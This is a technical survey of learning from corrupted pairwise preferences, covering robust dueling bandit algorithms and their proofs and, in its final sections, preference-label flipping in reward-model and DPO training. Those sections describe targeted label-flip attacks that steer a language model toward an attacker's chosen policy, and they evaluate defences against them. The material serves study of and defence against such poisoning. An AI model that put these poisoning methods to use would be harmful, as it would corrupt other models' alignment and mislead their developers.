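Without flips, the bound for RCDB-S drops below RCDB's after about 14,000 rounds if B = 1, but only after about 30 trillion rounds if B = 5. The fixed term comes from an early phase when the learner can't yet rule out large utility differences, so it has to use slopes close to κ.

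The corruption term still contains 1/κ because a strong adversary can save its flips for saturated comparisons, where each flip changes the estimate most. Suppose a learner has compared one pair 149 times. If Δ = 5, the better option typically wins 148 times, and turning one of those wins into a loss lowers the estimated difference from 5.0 to 4.3. If the options are tied, one flip moves the estimate by only 0.03. RCDB-S also calculates its weights from the first matrix, which uses κ throughout. Its guarantee is B times weaker than RCDB's for each flip, so in theory it is the better choice only when flips are few and the run is long.

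### Experiments with RCDB

Di and colleagues tested RCDB, but not RCDB-S, on simulated choices with a logistic link. There were five features and 32 options, one for each combination of a high or low value of every feature. The coefficients were random, with a length of 2. Each run had 2,000 rounds and 45 flips, which is √T rounded up, and the results are averages over ten runs. The adversary used one of four strategies:

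- **Greedy:** it flips the first 45 answers.
- **Random:** it flips each answer with a fixed probability until it has used all 45 flips.
- **Adversarial:** it flips an answer only if the person chose the better option, so it doesn't waste flips on answers that were already wrong.
- **Misleading:** it picks one inferior option and makes it win every comparison until the flips run out.

The other three algorithms were MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB, which also assume linear utilities but give every answer the same weight. MaxInP keeps a set of options that could still be the best and shows the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. CoLSTIM picks the option with the highest randomly perturbed estimate, then pairs it with its strongest competitor. MaxPairUCB picks pairs in the same way as RCDB, so comparing the two shows the effect of the weights.

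RCDB had the lowest regret under all four strategies. CoLSTIM came closest under the greedy and random strategies but was the most vulnerable to the misleading one. The adversarial strategy led to much higher regret than the greedy and random ones. The researchers tuned the other algorithms separately for each strategy but used one setting based on C for RCDB. However, they gave RCDB the true value of C, which a real learner wouldn't have. When they raised C from 20 to 200 in a further test with the greedy strategy, regret grew roughly in proportion to C, and RCDB's remained the lowest.

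These results are good evidence that the weights help, but weaker evidence that RCDB withstands the worst attacks. By the paper's formula, the first answer would have a weight of only about 0.09, so the greedy adversary uses its flips when answers count least. None of the four strategies waits for saturated comparisons, where flips are most harmful according to the theory. The set of options also never changes, so the experiments don't test changing contexts.

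They also do not test the regret bound. With the constants from the proof and 95% confidence, the bound for this setting is about 3 million, but even showing the two worst possible options in every round would give a regret of at most 16,000.

### Late answers and features seen afterwards

In many applications, the learner has to choose the next pair before it has received all the earlier answers. Some features also become visible only after the choice, such as how long a delivery took and whether the food arrived hot. Oh deals with both problems, as well as flips, in an algorithm called RCDP-UCB. Each round goes like this:

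1. The learner predicts the later features of each option from the ones it can already see, using a model trained on earlier rounds.
2. The first option is the one with the highest estimated utility.
3. The second is the one with the highest sum of estimated utility and a bonus for uncertainty about how it compares with the first.
4. The learner observes the actual later features of both options, gives the comparison a weight of min(1, α/s) and adds it to its matrix straight away.
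5. When an answer arrives, perhaps many rounds later, the learner includes it in the estimate with the weight it already has.

Picking the options one after the other takes less computation than RCDB's search over all pairs. With 1,000 options, the learner evaluates about 2,000 candidates instead of half a million pairs.

The matrix includes comparisons whose answers are still missing. This keeps the learner from repeatedly exploring the same kind of difference while it waits, and it keeps late answers from changing the weights. In the proof, a missing answer acts much like a flipped one, and its effect on the estimate is at most a small multiple of α.

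The remaining step is to bound how many answers can be missing at once. If D answers are missing, their delays must add up to at least D²/2, because the older a comparison is, the longer its answer must have been delayed. An adversary who can add a total delay of Λ rounds can therefore keep at most √(2Λ) answers missing at once, or about 141 if Λ is 10,000. If delays are random, the number missing is roughly the mean delay.

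Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on κ, the regret is of order d(√T + C + D), plus a term for errors in predicting the later features. D is now √Λ for adversarial delays or the mean delay for random ones. If the prediction errors shrink like t^(−a), where a is at most 1/2, the extra term grows like T^(1−a). It is no worse than √T when the later features are a linear function of the earlier ones, but it grows like T^(3/4) if a is 1/4.

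Running the learner doesn't require knowing whether the delays are random or adversarial, but it does require the sum of C and D to set α = √d/(C + D). A developer can estimate typical delays from past records, but C is as hard to know here as for RCDB.

The analysis also assumes that the examples used to train the prediction model are independent draws from one distribution, and that the model becomes accurate for every option. But the learner observes later features only for the options it shows, and it tends to show those that look good. If the model wrongly predicts that a restaurant delivers slowly, the app may never show that restaurant and so never discover the error.

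Oh simulated 2,000 rounds with ten options, ten initial features and 25 flips. Delays were either adversarial, with a total of 10,000 rounds, or random, with a mean of 100 rounds. RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB and the three algorithms from the earlier experiments, both without later features and when all the algorithms learned to predict them. The test without later features is meant to isolate the effect of the weights, but RCDP-UCB also picks pairs differently from RCDB, which could explain part of the improvement. RCDP-UCB's advantage over RCDB grew as the number of features rose from 10 to 30.

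The last set of tests used real data with simulated preferences. The paper reports results for three of the eight datasets it mentions: telescope signals, satellite images and emails. Some features of each item were hidden until after the choice. An item's utility was its class number, so the simulated person always valued higher-numbered classes more. RCDP-UCB again had the lowest regret. This suggests the method can work when utility is only roughly linear, but the flips and delays were also simulated.

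## Learning over a continuous range of options

A linear utility can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. If a person likes some sugar in their lemonade but not too much, a weighted sum of features still puts the best drink at one end of the range. The learner could add the square of the sugar content as a feature, but this requires guessing the right features in advance.

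The algorithms in this section don't need that guess. They treat options as points in a continuous d-dimensional space, such as all possible recipes with d ingredients, and assume that utility is concave. A straight line between two points on the graph of a concave function never rises above the graph, so the learner can't get stuck on a lower peak. It can start anywhere and move toward higher utility, but it has to work out the direction from the person's choices.

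### Dueling bandit gradient descent

The algorithm that Yue and Joachims proposed in 2009 keeps one current point and tests it against random neighbours. In each round, the learner:

1. draws a random direction u and places a challenger at distance δ from the current point in that direction;
2. shows the current point and the challenger;
3. moves a smaller distance γ in the direction u if the challenger wins, and stays put otherwise.

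If the challenger or the new point would fall outside the permitted range, the learner uses the nearest permitted point.

Suppose the only choice is the number of teaspoons of sugar, x, and the person's utility is −(x − 3)²/2, which peaks at 3. The current recipe has 1 teaspoon and δ is 0.5, so the challenger has 1.5 or 0.5 teaspoons with equal probability. Under the logistic link, the sweeter challenger wins 70.6% of the time and the less sweet one 24.5%. The learner therefore moves towards more sugar by an average of γ × (0.706 − 0.245)/2 = 0.23γ, although a single answer can move it the wrong way.

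This is a gradient because the learner's average move is proportional to the average slope of the curve that plots the challenger's chance of winning against its sugar content. Between 0.5 and 1.5 teaspoons, the average slope is 0.461, and the average move is γδ times that. The slope at 1 teaspoon is 0.5, which is the slope of the utility (2) times the slope of the logistic link at a tie (1/4). In d dimensions, the same method estimates the direction of steepest ascent. If the answer is 1 when the challenger wins and 0 when it loses, the answer times (d/δ)u equals, on average, the gradient of the win probability smoothed over a ball of radius δ.

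Errors in the answers can cancel this gradient. Suppose the person undervalues each extra half teaspoon by 1. The perceived difference in utility is then −0.125 for both challengers, so each wins 46.9% of the time and the learner no longer drifts towards more sugar. If δ were 0.05, an error of 0.1 would be enough, so close comparisons are easier to corrupt.

Nearby challengers give noisier gradient estimates, because each win by a challenger contributes d/δ to the estimate, where d is the number of dimensions and δ is the challenger's distance from the current point. But a distant challenger may be a bad option, and comparing against it gives less information about the slope at the current point. Yue and Joachims show that when the number of comparisons T is large, the regret, measured in choice probability, is at most about 2Rd√T/δ + 13δLT, where R is the radius of the space and L is the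 steepest slope of the choice probability. Making δ proportional to T^(−1/4) balances the two terms and gives a regret of order T^(3/4).

In their simulations with 50 dimensions, the algorithm performed about as well as a similar one that saw the exact choice probabilities. They also tuned a search engine with 367 adjustable weights, using real queries but simulated users. The final ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.557 and 0.595 for all 20 combinations of δ and γ, so the method isn't very sensitive to these settings.

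### RoSMID

A learner can do better if utility is smooth and strongly concave, which means it falls away from its peak at least as fast as some parabola. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, proved a regret bound of order √(T log T) under these conditions. Ignoring constants, this is about 3,700 for a million rounds, compared with 31,600 for T^(3/4). Cheng and colleagues adapted Kumagai's algorithm to people whose errors shrink over time, and called the result RoSMID ("Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling").

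RoSMID uses a barrier, a convex function that rises to infinity at the edge of the permitted range. For options between −1 and 1, one such barrier is −ln(1 − a) − ln(1 + a). The learner adds a fixed multiple of a² and, in every round, λη/2 times the squared distance to the current point, where η is the learning rate and λ is a constant. Let H be the curvature of the total at the current point, which is a matrix when there are several dimensions. Each round then has three steps:

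1. **Perturbation:** the learner draws a random unit vector u and shows the current point a with a challenger at a + H^(−1/2)u.
2. **Gradient estimate:** if the current point wins, the estimate g is d·H^(1/2)u. If the challenger wins, g is zero.
3. **Mirror step:** the learner subtracts ηg from the slope of the barrier function (with its added terms) at a, and moves to the point where the function has this new slope.

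The learner therefore moves away from challengers that lose. Moving towards challengers that win would have the same average effect, because the random directions cancel out. The algorithm printed in both papers has a sign error that makes it move away from challengers that win, but the proofs use the version that moves away from challengers that lose.

The table shows one step in one dimension, with η = 0.1 and only the barrier. The challenger lies above the current point and loses.

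| Current point | Curvature H | Distance to challenger | Gradient estimate g | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 |

The barrier curves sharply near the edge, so the challenger is closer to the current option and the step is shorter. Kumagai notes that with a suitable barrier, the challenger never falls outside the permitted range. The squared distances also add λη to the curvature in every round, which gradually brings the challengers closer to the current option.

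The part that Cheng and colleagues changed is the learning rate:

η = √(log T) / (d·T^max(0.5, ρ))

With five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, η is 0.0021 if the imperfection rate ρ is 0.5 or less, and 0.00012 if ρ is 0.75. A lower η makes each wrong answer move the learner less. It also makes the curvature grow more slowly, so the challengers stay further away, where differences in utility are larger compared with the person's errors.

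The resulting regret is of order d·T^max(0.5, ρ), ignoring logarithms. A rough calculation shows where T^ρ comes from. Suppose the learner is at distance s from a smooth peak and its challengers are also about s away. The two options then differ in utility by roughly s², so an error of size e can hide the difference only when s is below about √e. At that distance, each option loses about e in utility. If the final errors are about T^(ρ−1), the total loss over T rounds is about T^ρ. The lower bound for such errors grows with T at the same rate, so a learner can't do much better in the worst case.

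RoSMID doesn't have to list the options or fit a formula for utility, but its computation per round grows as d³, which is about 50 million operations for a search engine with 367 weights. The computation per round of dueling bandit gradient descent grows in proportion to d.

### The four stages of the proof

1. **Gradient bias.** Suppose an error changes the current point's chance of winning by p. The resulting bias in the gradient estimate has size at most dp√h, where h is the largest curvature in any direction. Because h grows over time, the same error does more damage late in the run.
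2. **Splitting the regret.** The regret is at most a decision term plus a feedback error. The decision term, of order (log T)/η + d²ηT, is what the learner would lose with honest answers. The feedback error is twice the sum, over all rounds, of the bias multiplied by the displacement from the peak (as a dot product).
3. **Bounding the feedback error.** Strong concavity means that a point with a small loss in utility must be near the peak. More precisely, its distance is at most a constant times the square root of its loss. The feedback error therefore becomes smaller as the learner improves.
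4. **Repeated tightening.** The bound on regret now depends on the regret itself. If the regret is known to be at most of order T^x, the square roots of the losses add up to at most order T^((1+x)/2). With the prescribed learning rate and errors that shrink like t^(ρ−1), the feedback error is then at most of order T^((x+ρ)/2), plus terms of order T^ρ.

For ρ = 0.75, using only the fact that distances are bounded gives an exponent of 0.875. Putting that back into the last stage gives 0.8125, then 0.781, and so on towards 0.75. Each pass halves the excess over ρ. (The lemma printed for this stage omits a factor of √T, but the next step of the proof restores it.)

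The repetition isn't necessary. The inequality has the form Y ≤ A + B√Y, where Y is the regret. The term B√Y is at most Y/2 + B²/2, so Y ≤ 2A + B².

The same shortcut shows what happens if the learner gets ρ wrong. If it assumes too high a value, its regret bound still holds but grows like T to the power of that value, so it may learn more slowly than necessary. If it assumes 0.5 when ρ is really 0.6, the bound is of order T^0.7. If ρ is really 0.75, the bound grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees that the learner improves. Getting ρ wrong matters in practice because the evidence that annotators improve at all is mixed.

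### Errors of unknown size and timing

The first three stages of the proof apply to any corruption. Cheng and colleagues use them to analyse both algorithms when the shifts in perceived utility add up to at most order T^ρ but can come at any time, and the learner doesn't know ρ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- **RoSMID**, with η proportional to T^(−q) for some q from 0.5 up to 1: dT^q + √d·T^((1−q)/2+ρ) + dT^ρ
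- **Dueling bandit gradient descent**, with δ proportional to T^(−r) for some r up to 0.25: √d·(T^(1−r) + T^(r+ρ))

With the fastest settings, q = 0.5 and r = 0.25, both bounds contain a term of order T^(0.25+ρ). They therefore grow more slowly than T as long as ρ is below 0.75, meaning the total shift grows more slowly than T^(3/4). The extra factor of T^0.25 arises because an adversary can concentrate its errors on close comparisons. In dueling bandit gradient descent, challengers are always about T^(−0.25) away, and in RoSMID they get that close near the end.

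| Algorithm and setting | Regret bound with honest answers | Regret stays sublinear if the total shift grows more slowly than |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, r = 0.25 | T^0.75 | T^0.75 |
| Gradient descent, r = 0.1 | T^0.9 | T^0.9 |
| RoSMID, q = 0.5 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| RoSMID, q = 0.8 | T^0.8 | T^0.9 |
| RoSMID, q = 0.9 | T^0.9 | T^0.95 |

RoSMID has the better tradeoff, but it needs strong concavity. Gradient descent's bounds hold for any concave utility.

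### Why robustness costs speed

With strongly concave utilities, as with linear ones, learners that do better with honest answers are easier to fool. Cheng and colleagues prove this using an example with two ingredients, in amounts a and b that add up to at most 1. Ann's utility is a − (a² + b²)/2, so her favourite recipe is all of the first ingredient. Ben's is a + b − (a² + b²)/2, so he likes an even mixture best.

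Suppose a learner's regret with Ann is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, counting the utility lost by both options.

1. For Ann, a recipe with an amount b of the second ingredient loses at least b². The values of b² therefore add up to at most 1,000 over the two million recipes shown.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the values of b themselves add up to at most √(2,000,000 × 1,000), or about 44,700.
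3. An adversary can make Ben answer like Ann by hiding the value of the second ingredient. The shift this takes in each round is at most the total amount of that ingredient in the two recipes, so the shifts add up to at most 44,700, less than 0.05 per round.
4. The learner then treats Ben like Ann and mostly shows recipes close to her favourite. Each of these costs Ben about 0.25, for a total regret of about 500,000.

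If the learner's regret with Ann were 10,000, the adversary might need a total shift of up to 141,000. So when the regret with honest answers is ten times as large, the corruption needed grows by at most a factor of about three.

If a learner's regret with honest answers is of order T^x, shifts adding up to order T^((1+x)/2) can make its regret linear. RoSMID's bound guarantees sublinear regret for any total that grows more slowly than T^((1+q)/2). Its regret with honest answers therefore can't grow more slowly than T^q on every problem, because a total below that threshold could then make its regret linear. A similar argument with linear utilities shows that dueling bandit gradient descent must have regret of order T^(1−r) on some problem.

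To resist larger errors, the learner has to keep comparing options that are further apart. This makes exploration less efficient when the answers are honest, because the more distant options didn't need to be shown.

### Simulations

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations with five-dimensional options, 100,000 rounds and a logistic link. The options filled a ball of radius 10, and the utility of option a was θ·a − |a|²/2. The best option was θ, a random point on the surface of the ball. They averaged five runs and estimated the growth of regret from the slope of a log-log plot over the last 1% of rounds. A slope of 0.6 suggests growth like T^0.6.

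When RoSMID was given ρ, the slope was below ρ for every tested value that was at least 0.5 and less than 1. The researchers then withheld ρ, used the fastest settings and compared the algorithms with Sparring and with Doubler, another method from Ailon and colleagues. Doubler draws one option from a distribution that stays fixed for long stretches, while an ordinary bandit learner picks the other. For ρ = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, RoSMID performed best. Sparring came close, although it has no guarantee in this setting, and Doubler, whose guarantee requires a linear link, performed worst.

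More cautious settings had the predicted effect. With q = 0.9 and r = 0.05, both algorithms had slopes below 1 even for ρ = 0.95. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.1, regret grew more slowly for ρ = 0.5 but linearly for ρ = 0.95.

The slopes are weak evidence about long-run growth. Over such a short window, the slope is roughly the current regret per round divided by the average regret per round so far. Suppose a learner incurs a regret of 10,000 early on, plus 0.05 in every round. Its regret grows linearly, but after 100,000 rounds the slope is only 0.33. A slope below 1 may therefore mean only that the learner did worse at the start.

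The experiments don't test the size of the theoretical bound either. Utilities in this ball range from −150 to 50, so the smallest slope of the logistic link, κ, is about 10^(−87). The constants in RoSMID's guarantee include 1/κ, so the bound is far above the largest possible regret.

All the preferences came from a simulated person who followed the logistic link, had a utility with a single smooth peak and made errors within the assumed limits. The results therefore can't show whether real people's preferences have this shape or whether their errors shrink at the assumed rate.

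### Can a learner do better against arbitrary errors?

Cheng and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order d√T + dT^ρ for strongly concave utilities when errors can come at any time. Such an algorithm would need some information about ρ, because the argument with Ann and Ben shows that an algorithm with regret of order √T on honest answers can fail completely once the total shift reaches order T^0.75. Even if ρ is known, the best exponent RoSMID's bound can give is (1 + 2ρ)/3, by setting q to that value. For ρ = 0.6, this gives T^0.73 rather than T^0.6.

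The question still appears to be open in late 2026. The closest result is in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, whose algorithm has regret of order d√T + dC against a strong adversary with a known budget C. It works for a continuous range of options but needs numerical rewards and linear utilities. A linear utility has the same slope everywhere, so it isn't clear that the method would carry over.

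*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) studies comparisons when the utility function changes from round to round. The learner compares two points on opposite sides of its current position. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is of order T^(3/4) for concave utilities, T^(2/3) if they are also smooth or strongly concave, and √T if they are both.

Their analysis also implies a regret bound for ordinary misjudgments, though it doesn't deal with corruption. Suppose that in round t the person misjudges every option's utility by at most t^(ρ−1), and the perceived utility is still smooth and strongly concave. The learner can treat the perceived utilities as the changing function. Measuring loss by the true utilities instead adds at most 2t^(ρ−1) in round t, so for a fixed number of dimensions the total regret is of order √T + T^ρ. Unlike RoSMID, this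 learner doesn't need to know ρ.

This doesn't settle the open question, because the theorem requires the perceived utilities to be fixed in advance, independent of what the learner shows. It also measures the error in each round by the largest misjudgment of any option, shown or not. The adversary who makes Ben answer like Ann needs only small shifts because the learner rarely shows recipes with much of the second ingredient. But under this measure, hiding that ingredient's value is an error of 1 in every round, because Ben would misjudge a recipe made entirely from it by 1.

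## Corrupted comparisons in the training of language models

The learners described so far choose their own pairs. Developers of language models more often train on a stored dataset, in which each entry has a prompt, two responses and a recorded choice. Researchers measure the result by the suboptimality gap, which is the average utility of the best policy minus that of the trained one. Regret isn't a useful measure here, because the learner doesn't show responses to anyone while it trains.

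A dueling bandit learner that is uncertain about a pair of responses can ask people to compare them again, or choose a more informative pair. With stored data it can do neither, so it can't collect more answers to outweigh a flipped one. It also can't learn about kinds of responses that are missing from the data. If every comparison is between two short answers, the dataset contains no evidence of what people think of long ones.

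GINOP and RCDB favour options that might turn out to be good, because showing them reveals whether they are. A learner limited to stored data gets no new comparisons to correct its mistakes, so a safer rule is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest utility consistent with the data.

An adversary can inspect the whole dataset before deciding which comparisons to flip, whereas in a bandit problem even a strong adversary can't see later rounds. But the learner can also examine every pair before training.

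### Reward models and direct preference optimization

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have adapted to output a single number, the score. After fitting it to the comparisons, they use reinforcement learning to adjust a second model, the policy, so that its responses score highly but the policy does not drift too far from a reference policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy without training a reward model. Like Kallus's learners, it computes utility differences from the policy's log-ratios, but it multiplies the log-ratios by a constant β that the developer chooses.

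Reward modelling and DPO both minimize the logistic loss −ln σ(z), where z is the estimated utility of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. In reward modelling, z is the difference between two scores, while in DPO it is β times the difference between two log-ratios.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose answers are flipped at random with a known probability ε. The goal is a corrected loss whose average over the flips equals L, the loss on the person's actual answer. Let R be the loss on the reverse of that answer. One form to try for the corrected loss is a × (loss on the recorded answer) + b × (loss on its reverse), where a and b are constants.

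1. With probability 1 − ε the record is right, and the corrected loss is aL + bR. With probability ε it is wrong, and the corrected loss is aR + bL.
2. The average is [(1 − ε)a + εb]L + [εa + (1 − ε)b]R.
3. This equals L if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, which gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss is therefore

((1 − ε) × loss of the recorded answer − ε × loss of the reverse) / (1 − 2ε)

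The table gives a numerical check of this for one pair with ε = 0.2, where the model assigns 80% probability to the person's actual answer. The clean loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223.

| Record | Probability | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 0.223 | −0.239 |
| Flipped | 20% | 1.609 | 2.072 |
| Average | | 0.500 | 0.223 |

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced this correction for DPO and noted that it also works for reward models. They analyzed log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to e^(φ·θ) for d known features φ. They proved that if the data cover those features well, the suboptimality gap is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for n comparisons, leaving out factors for coverage, β and the slope of the link. Flips thus multiply the data needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for estimating the difference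 between two tied options.

An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the two losses in proportions 1 − ε and ε instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the estimates too close to zero. Suppose Δ = 2, ε = 0.2 and the learner has plenty of answers about the pair. The ordinary loss gives an estimate of 0.99, the smoothed loss 0.56 and the corrected loss 2.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also reject fitting the flipped link, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), because the average of its loss isn't the clean loss. This objection is weak because, with enough data, the utilities that best fit the flipped link are still the right ones. The real drawback is that the loss isn't convex, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

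The corrected loss has a weakness when a pair appears only once. It falls without limit as z grows, so a model flexible enough to memorize individual comparisons can always lower it by assigning a higher probability to the recorded answer, even if that answer was flipped. The errors cancel only if the model must fit many comparisons with the same parameters.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large, a small, old language model, learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. DPO trained on the unflipped preferences also scored 0.99. With reward models, the scores were 0.94 for the corrected loss and 0.78 for the ordinary one.

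The second experiment used real human preferences, for which the flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried four rates, and 0.1 worked best. This isn't necessarily the annotators' true flip rate, since the correction also changes how strongly the model fits every answer. With Llama-2-7b, a larger model, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses improved by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO.

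### When an adversary flips a fixed share

In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) let an adversary inspect the dataset and change up to a share α of the answers. They show that reward modelling with linear utilities and DPO with log-linear policies both reduce to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so one analysis covers both.

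If the data vary enough in every direction, the suboptimality gap for reward modelling is at most of order (α + 1/√n)/(κξ), where α is the fraction of corrupted answers and ξ measures how much the features vary in the direction that the data cover least. If the data cover some directions barely or not at all, the bound contains √α instead of α. Flipping 1% of the answers then contributes 0.1 instead of 0.01, before the other factors.

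More data reduces the second part of the bound but not α, and dueling bandits have the same limitation. At the best possible value of ξ, 1/d, the corruption term is dα/κ. RCDB's corruption term, dC/κ, is the same when averaged over T rounds, with α = C/T. If a fixed share of the answers is corrupt, C grows with T and the learner doesn't recover in either setting. If the number of flips is fixed, their effect fades in both settings as the data grows.

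Coverage matters more for DPO than for a pessimistic learner with a reward model, which needs data that cover the good policy it is meant to match. DPO doesn't track uncertainty, and its guarantee requires coverage of every policy in the class. For log-linear policies and random flips, Zhou and colleagues also improved the general guarantee for the corrected loss from order n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2), without requiring good coverage in every direction.

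People can keep their preferences private by randomly reversing their answers at a known rate ε. The corrected loss can undo these reversals on average, but it also multiplies the weight of each recorded answer by 1/(1 − 2ε). An adversary who corrupts answers after the random reversals therefore does 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much damage. If the adversary acts first, the reversals undo part of the corruption, which cancels the extra factor.

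A small test with GPT-2 Large and 1,697 synthetic comparisons about finance is consistent with this. With 38% random reversals and 10% corruption, the trained model beat the starting model 64% of the time if the corruption came before the reversals and 59% if it came after. With 27% reversals, the win rates were 70% and 65%, but results varied by about five points between runs, so that gap could be due to chance.

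### Defending against targeted flips

An attacker who wants to steer a model will choose which preference labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence for log-linear policies with known features. The defender knows an upper limit C on the number of flips, but not which labels were flipped, and has no clean data to check against.

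The method rests on a simple property of the logistic loss. Let v be the difference between the winner's and the loser's features. The gradient of the loss is −βσ(−z)v for the recorded answer and would be βσ(z)v for the reverse. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, a flip always shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the policy's current parameters. The learner can therefore calculate each pair's impact, β times the length of v, before training. In the version called Trim-K, the learner:

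1. ranks all pairs by impact;
2. discards the C pairs with the highest impact;
3. runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

Soft-Trim-K keeps those C pairs but gives them lower weights, which are smallest at the top of the ranking and rise to almost 1 at the cutoff. Like RCDB's weights, both rules work without the recorded answer and aren't meant to detect lies. But RCDB gives less weight to comparisons in rarely tested directions, while impact depends only on how different the two responses are.

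The guarantee limits how far the gradient can move from its value on the full, clean dataset. Let S be the total impact of the top C pairs, m the impact of the next pair and n the number of pairs. For Trim-K, the limit in closed form is

(S + Cm)/n + Cm/(n − C)

The first part covers the clean information the learner discards, and the second covers the flips that remain. If training stays within a bounded region, the error in the final coefficients is at most this limit divided by the curvature of the loss, no matter how long training lasts.

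This formula doesn't show that trimming helps. By the same reasoning, flips can move ordinary DPO's gradient by at most S/n, which is never larger than the formula's bound. Trimming can still help if discarding those pairs changes the clean gradient much less than the formula allows, but that depends on the data. Yang, Xu and Lai also say that the theorem is not a ranking of methods.

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the pairs flipped. A small text model turned each response into 384 fixed features, and training adjusted only the coefficients of those features. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns without flips, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better, and zero means the flips had no effect. The versions with a penalty also discourage movement away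 from the starting policy.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Flip-corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

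Of the methods compared here, the corrected loss is the best against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones. With ε = 0.3, each flip shifts its gradient 2.5 times as much as in ordinary DPO, and targeted flips don't cancel out.

Trim-K does best when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K discards. The targeted attacker instead flips pairs that together make a policy of its choice look like the best fit to the data, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the penalty. WDPO, an existing method for data that differ from the conditions of use, did better still, at 0.103.

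The penalty works by limiting what the model learns from both honest and false answers. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean solution through the starting point. The target was 40.3 from the clean solution, so the starting point, midway between them, must have been about 20.2 from the clean solution. Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 away, so its coefficients ended up slightly further from the clean solution than if it had not trained at all.

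The paper acknowledges that flipping 30% of the answers is a severe test. In smaller tests with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat undefended DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the answers. When the attacker flipped 5%, they ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did.

### What random flips did to trained models

Several experiments from 2026 flipped labels at random in the training of larger models and found that reward models kept most of their ability to rank responses. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and one model's accuracy stayed above 61% when 30% of the labels were wrong. However, the average difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily, as expected with random flips. A developer who checks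 only accuracy could miss this change, which matters when a policy trades reward against distance from the reference.

At a 50% flip rate, the labels contain no information about preferences, but the reward model's scores still followed the length of the response. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.3% on a standard benchmark after clean training and 53.2% after training on entirely random labels. Guessing gives 50%.

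Corrupted comparisons also make trained policies worse. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, by 8.7%. The win rate of the paper's method, which penalizes only the words it scores as risky in rejected responses, fell by 2.9%.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons and gave less weight to those whose labels looked flipped. Its win rate against DPO trained on clean labels was 53.4% when 10% of its own training labels were flipped, 53.7% at 20% and 55.1% at 30%. Correcting flipped labels can't by itself make a method better than DPO trained on clean labels, so the weights must also do something else, perhaps reduce overfitting or the influence of errors already in the dataset. At most half of the labels that the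 method flagged were actually flipped.

Newer papers drop the assumption of a single flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the pair, including the response lengths, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) allows for pairs with no clear preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors depend on the prompt, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. That disagreement is weak evidence for varying flip rates, since the logistic link predicts more disagreement about close pairs even if nobody makes a mistake. Different error rates on pairs with equally obvious winners would be better evidence.

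### Collecting comparisons in rounds

A developer can also alternate between training and collecting new comparisons, which brings the problem closer to a dueling bandit. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests dueling bandit rules against common heuristics for choosing which responses to compare, and evaluates them by the quality of the models trained on the resulting data.

The principles of choosing informative pairs and limiting the influence of each answer carry over to language models. Batches should also cause little difficulty. Oh's argument about late answers depends on how many are missing at once, so sending out 1,000 comparisons at a time adds a term of order 1,000d to the regret. When T is one million comparisons, this term is no larger than d√T.

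Regret applies less well to language model training. It matters if chatbot users are choosing between two responses they need, but a paid annotator loses little by reading two bad ones. With paid annotators, the developer cares only about the final model and can explore much more freely than a low-regret algorithm would.

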